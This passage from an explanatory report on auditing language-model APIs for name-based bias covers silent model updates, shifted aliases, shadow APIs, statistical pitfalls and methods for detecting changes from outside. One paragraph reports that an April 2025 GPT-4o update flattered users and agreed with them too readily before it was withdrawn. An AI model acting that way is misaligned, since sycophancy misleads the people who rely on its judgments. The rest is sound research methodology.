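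The system that serves a snapshot can also change. A provider might store the model's numbers with fewer digits to save money, install new software or add hidden instructions. An intermediary such as OpenRouter might send consecutive requests to different companies. Providers seldom announce such changes, and outsiders see them only as a shift in the answers or, on some services, a new system fingerprint. The tianpan.co blog post *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* advises researchers to group their results by fingerprint and never compare across groups. That could work on a service with two or three fingerprints, but Bellibatlu and colleagues saw 48 in 400 calls on Groq, where each group would have averaged about eight answers.

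When a provider retires a snapshot, requests for it may fail, which is hard to miss. But some providers redirect the old name to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January 2026. The replacement has about twice as many parameters. Together AI recorded the change in a public changelog, but a researcher who did not read it could have kept collecting answers from the new model under the old model's name and version number.

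### How an update creates a group difference

Suppose the name has no effect, and the researcher runs 500 Greg prompts on Monday and 500 Jamal prompts on Tuesday. On Monday night the provider moves the alias to a version that blames tenants in 70% of runs instead of 60%. She gets about 300 *blame* verdicts for Greg and 350 for Jamal. The ten-point gap is 3.3 standard errors from zero, so a significance test gives a p-value of about 0.001.

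Collecting more answers in the same order would make the false result look more certain. Measuring both noise floors would not reveal the problem, because she would get 48% for Greg and 42% for Jamal, which are correct for Monday's and Tuesday's models respectively.

In general, the false gap depends on how unevenly the update divides the two names:

$$\text{false gap} = \Delta \,(a_{\text{Jamal}} - a_{\text{Greg}})$$

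Here $\Delta$ is the change in the verdict rate, and $a$ is the share of a name's prompts that ran after the update. In the example, all the Jamal prompts and none of the Greg prompts ran after it, so the gap is the full ten points. If the update had come halfway through the Jamal prompts, the gap would have been five points.

Sending the 1,000 prompts in random order removes the bias. If the update comes halfway through, roughly half of each name's prompts will run after it. The two shares will typically differ by about three percentage points, which adds about 0.3 points of random error to a comparison whose standard error is already 3 points. Sending the two prompts of each pair one after the other is even safer, because the update can then split at most one of the 500 pairs. The researcher should still randomize which name goes first in each pair. If Greg always went first and the service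 alternated between two servers, one would answer all the Greg prompts and the other all the Jamal prompts.

Researchers can easily break this rule by accident when a study grows. A researcher who adds a third name a month later may compare its new answers with the old answers for Greg to save money. If the model has changed, the third name will appear to have an effect. So will every other name she adds that month, and their agreement will look like confirmation. To avoid this, she has to collect new answers for Greg alongside those for the new names.

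Young and Matthews had a change of this kind on their own workstation. Another program was using the graphics processors when they loaded qwen3 14B, so only a third of the model ran on those processors, and the rest ran on the main processor, for the first 21 Q-Pain cases with stated identities. Different hardware can change a model's answers, but they reloaded the model only between cases, so all eight patient identities in a case ran on the same set-up and the comparisons remained fair. The split is visible in the saved timings, where each token took 176 milliseconds before the reload and 27 afterwards. The records from their first study have no timings, so nobody can check whether the same thing happened there.

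Even when the runs are in random order, a test that spans a model update averages the results of two models. If the name raised the rate of *blame* by 15 points before the update and had no effect after it, a test with half its runs on each side would show an effect of 7.5 points, which is wrong for both versions. If the researcher saved the time of each run, she can compare the first and second halves of her data and look for a jump.

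### Documented changes

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each number on a list was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number on the list was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The test therefore showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, though many people had taken the result as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

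Their objection matters less for a name-substitution test, because the test measures behaviour. If an employer's model switches from mostly accepting applicants to mostly rejecting them, people who apply after the switch are worse off, even if the model is as capable as before.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Such a model would probably favor the person describing a quarrel. A researcher who tested moral verdicts in ChatGPT that week could have measured a tendency that disappeared before she finished her analysis.

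Hidden instructions can change a model's behaviour too. In three incidents in 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. The company blamed two incidents on employees and one on a faulty update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of serving faults that had made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin et al., 2026). A fault that affects only some requests is difficult to notice from outside. If 16% of requests went to faulty servers that returned *blame* ten percentage points more often than the others, the overall rate would rise by only 1.6 points, and a test with 500 runs per name would usually miss the change.

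Some researchers do not even use the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, and finds that 187 academic papers had used them. An audit of three found evidence that some of their endpoints were serving a different model from the one advertised. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider.)

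### Detecting a change from outside

To detect a change, a researcher can save a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, send the prompts again later, and test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than the model's usual variation. A name-substitution test makes the same kind of comparison between names instead of dates.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply it to whole texts. They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. They then compare the average similarity within each collection with the average similarity between them:

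$$M = S_{\text{old, old}} + S_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,S_{\text{old, new}}$$

If nothing has changed, $M$ is zero on average. To see how large $M$ could be by chance, the researcher can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and recalculate $M$ each time. For one-word verdicts, where the similarity is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't, $M$ is exactly $2(p-q)^2$. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' identity, the flip rate exceeds the average of the two noise floors by half this amount.

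Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights and watermarked text, using 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would therefore miss a typical change of this kind about a quarter of the time. In the summer of 2024, they also tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. These are unlikely to be false alarms, because the researchers used a stricter threshold of 1% and failed an endpoint only if it was flagged in at least half of ten repetitions. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The three researchers disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded that company.

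Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B passed the check on prompts from Wikipedia and a set of programming problems, but failed it on general instructions. A service can therefore pass on one kind of prompt even though its responses to another kind have changed. A researcher who wants to know whether a change affects responses to her moral dilemmas should include some of them, without names, among the prompts she repeats.

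Gao and colleagues also mention that Fireworks AI disclosed using semantic caching, which can return a stored answer when a new prompt closely resembles an earlier one. The Greg and Jamal prompts differ by one word, so such a cache might return Greg's verdict for both and hide any effect of the name.

Shorter answers make a check cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick one option from a short list, such as a letter, number or colour. Models pick some options more often than others, and these frequencies differ from model to model. The researcher stores 1,000 answers to each of five such prompts. Later she collects 50 new answers to each, compares the old and new frequencies with a chi-squared test and combines the five p-values. The later check takes 250 requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models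 Miao and colleagues priced.

For those four models, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. That figure averages one comparison in which the model was unchanged with 15 in which another model had replaced it, so it mostly measures how well the test detects substitutions. The test could wrongly flag an unchanged model nearly 8% of the time and still reach that average.

The test also reacts to changes in settings. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and made small changes to its instructions, sampling settings or output limit. Some of these changes still caused frequent alarms on three of the four models. But some changes they had classed as large never caused an alarm for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash. An alarm therefore means that something about the service has changed, which could be the model or only a line of hidden instructions.

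If a service returns log-probabilities, researchers can detect much smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for the answer's first token. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages. In trials on altered copies of open models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. It could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

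The researchers checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, a month-long audit has about a 7% chance of including one, and a replication a year later has about a 58% chance of using an endpoint that has changed. The rate differed between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, whose users might have expected stability. The researchers had no independent record of changes to check their results against, and their high detection threshold would miss small changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

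Near-ties between answers can also reveal small changes to a model, because at temperature zero even a slight shift in the scores can change which answer the model gives. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts that return more than one answer at temperature zero, record 50 answers to each, and later check whether the model still gives the same set of answers. After even a small change to the model, one answer usually dominates.

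A few answers are not enough to check reliably whether a model has changed. If two answers are equally likely, three requests all return the same answer a quarter of the time even when the model has not changed, but ten requests do so only 0.2% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues sent three requests a day for each of up to five prompts, and counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days. They found changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days, including Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model. The rate was higher than in the earlier study, but the method and endpoints were different. Researchers cannot use Chauvin and colleagues' method on commercial models that no longer accept a temperature setting, but they can still use Miao and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts.

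For an open model, the researcher can compare the service with a copy on her own machine, so she needs no earlier answers from the service. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. It ranks one answer from the service among answers from the local copy, typically 100 of them according to *DiFR* (2025). If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

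### Why a failed replication is ambiguous

Suppose a study last year found a ten-point gap between the names Greg and Jamal, and a replication this year finds none. The original gap may have been due to chance or to a model update halfway through the test. The provider may also have changed the model between the two studies, changed a default setting, or removed the temperature control. Or the replication may have missed a real effect.

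The researcher can rule out the last possibility with more runs, but not the others. With 10,000 runs per name, she would know today's gap to within about 1.4 points, but she would learn nothing about last year's model, because none of the new answers came from it.

The original result and the replication may not conflict. An original gap of ten points with a standard error of four is significant, while a new gap of five points with the same standard error is not. But the two gaps differ by five points, and that difference has a standard error of 5.7, so there is no good evidence that anything changed.

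An update can cause a real change in the difference between two names' rates without changing how the model responds to the name. In the unpaid-rent case, the name Jamal raised the score gap from 1 to 2 and the rate of *blame* by 15 points. If an update makes the model harsher toward all tenants, adding 2 to both score gaps, the rates become 95% for Greg and 98% for Jamal. The difference in rates falls to 3 points, although the name Jamal still raises the score gap by 1.

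The Q-Pain cases show how hard it is to compare audits from different years. The Q-Pain paper tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 and reported statistically significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. When Young and Matthews tested newer models on 50 of the same cases, no difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They point out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 came before developers began training models to follow instructions and respond carefully to questions about race. That training may have removed the differences. But Young and Matthews also wrote a new prompt and required a fixed answer format, so the two audits differ in more than the model. Researchers can still test GPT-2 with the new prompt because OpenAI released its weights. They can't do the same with GPT-3, because OpenAI never released its weights and has withdrawn the original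 GPT-3 models from its service.

A researcher can make future replications of her study easier to interpret by saving the model's answers to a set of reference prompts when she runs it. For the models that Miao and colleagues priced, 5,000 reference answers cost less than a dollar. If a replication later fails, whoever runs it can first repeat the reference prompts and compare the answers. A clear difference would mean that the service had changed and that the replication had tested a different system from the original study. If the answers matched, an error in one of the two studies would become the more likely explanation, although the check could have missed a change that affected only the moral dilemmas.

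She also has to measure the noise floor again, because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues stress, a floor describes one model in one configuration.

### What researchers can preserve

The usual remedies protect against different kinds of change:

| Remedy | Provider moves an alias | Serving system changes | Provider retires the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a dated snapshot | Protects the test | No protection | No protection |
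| Fix the provider and precision | No protection | Prevents switches between providers, but not changes within one | No protection |
| Save every request and answer | Preserves the old answers | Preserves the old answers | Preserves the old answers |
| Run downloaded weights | Protects the test | Protects the test if the software and hardware stay the same | Protects the test |

Requesting a snapshot is as easy as requesting an alias, so there is little reason to audit an alias unless the product under study uses one. Young and Matthews also fixed the provider. They told OpenRouter to use one company for each model, turned off its fallback to other companies, and fixed the numerical precision where there was a choice. They also had OpenRouter reject any request with a setting the company didn't support, rather than silently drop the setting. These requirements limited their options. Only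 one endpoint for the model GLM-4.6 accepted both a seed and their answer format, and it served a heavily compressed version.

They also saved the exact text of each request in the larger study, the complete response and the time of every attempt. Their scripts recreate every number in the paper from these files. With records like these, other researchers can check the order of the prompts, look for a jump in the answers, or redo the analysis with the case as the unit of analysis. If the study ran each prompt more than once, they can also measure the old model's noise floor, but they cannot find out how that model would have treated a name that nobody tested.

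A researcher can put new questions to an old model only if she has downloaded her own copy of its weights. Open models used through a hosting company can still change, as the 34 changes to such models show. She also has to keep the same software version and type of graphics processor, since changing either can alter near-tied verdicts. Most leading commercial models cannot be downloaded. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but outsiders can replicate an old result only if the company also lets them query those models.

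### When the preserved model is out of date

A preserved model may no longer be the one that people use. An employer who screens applicants through an alias moves to the new version on the day the provider does. An audit of last year's snapshot may be perfectly repeatable, but it does not show how that employer's applicants are treated now.

Researchers still need the preserved model to check the original claim. To learn about the current model, they have to repeat the audit with the same cases and names when the model changes. The best time is while the provider still offers both versions, because they can then send prompts to both in random order and with the same settings. Once the old version is gone, they have to compare new answers with saved ones, and the difference includes the effects of anything else that has changed since then.

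Detecting a change in a gap takes more answers than detecting the gap itself. If 385 runs per name are enough to detect a ten-point gap in one version, detecting a ten-point change in the gap takes about 770 runs per name in each version. This raises the total from 770 answers to roughly 3,100.

Repeated audits also make false alarms more likely. If a model treats both names alike and a researcher tests it every month at the 5% level, she has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. She can run fewer full audits by using a cheap daily check for model changes and repeating the audit only when the check detects one. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their log-probability method in this way. She still needs an occasional full audit, because a change in how the model treats names might barely affect its answer to the letter "x".
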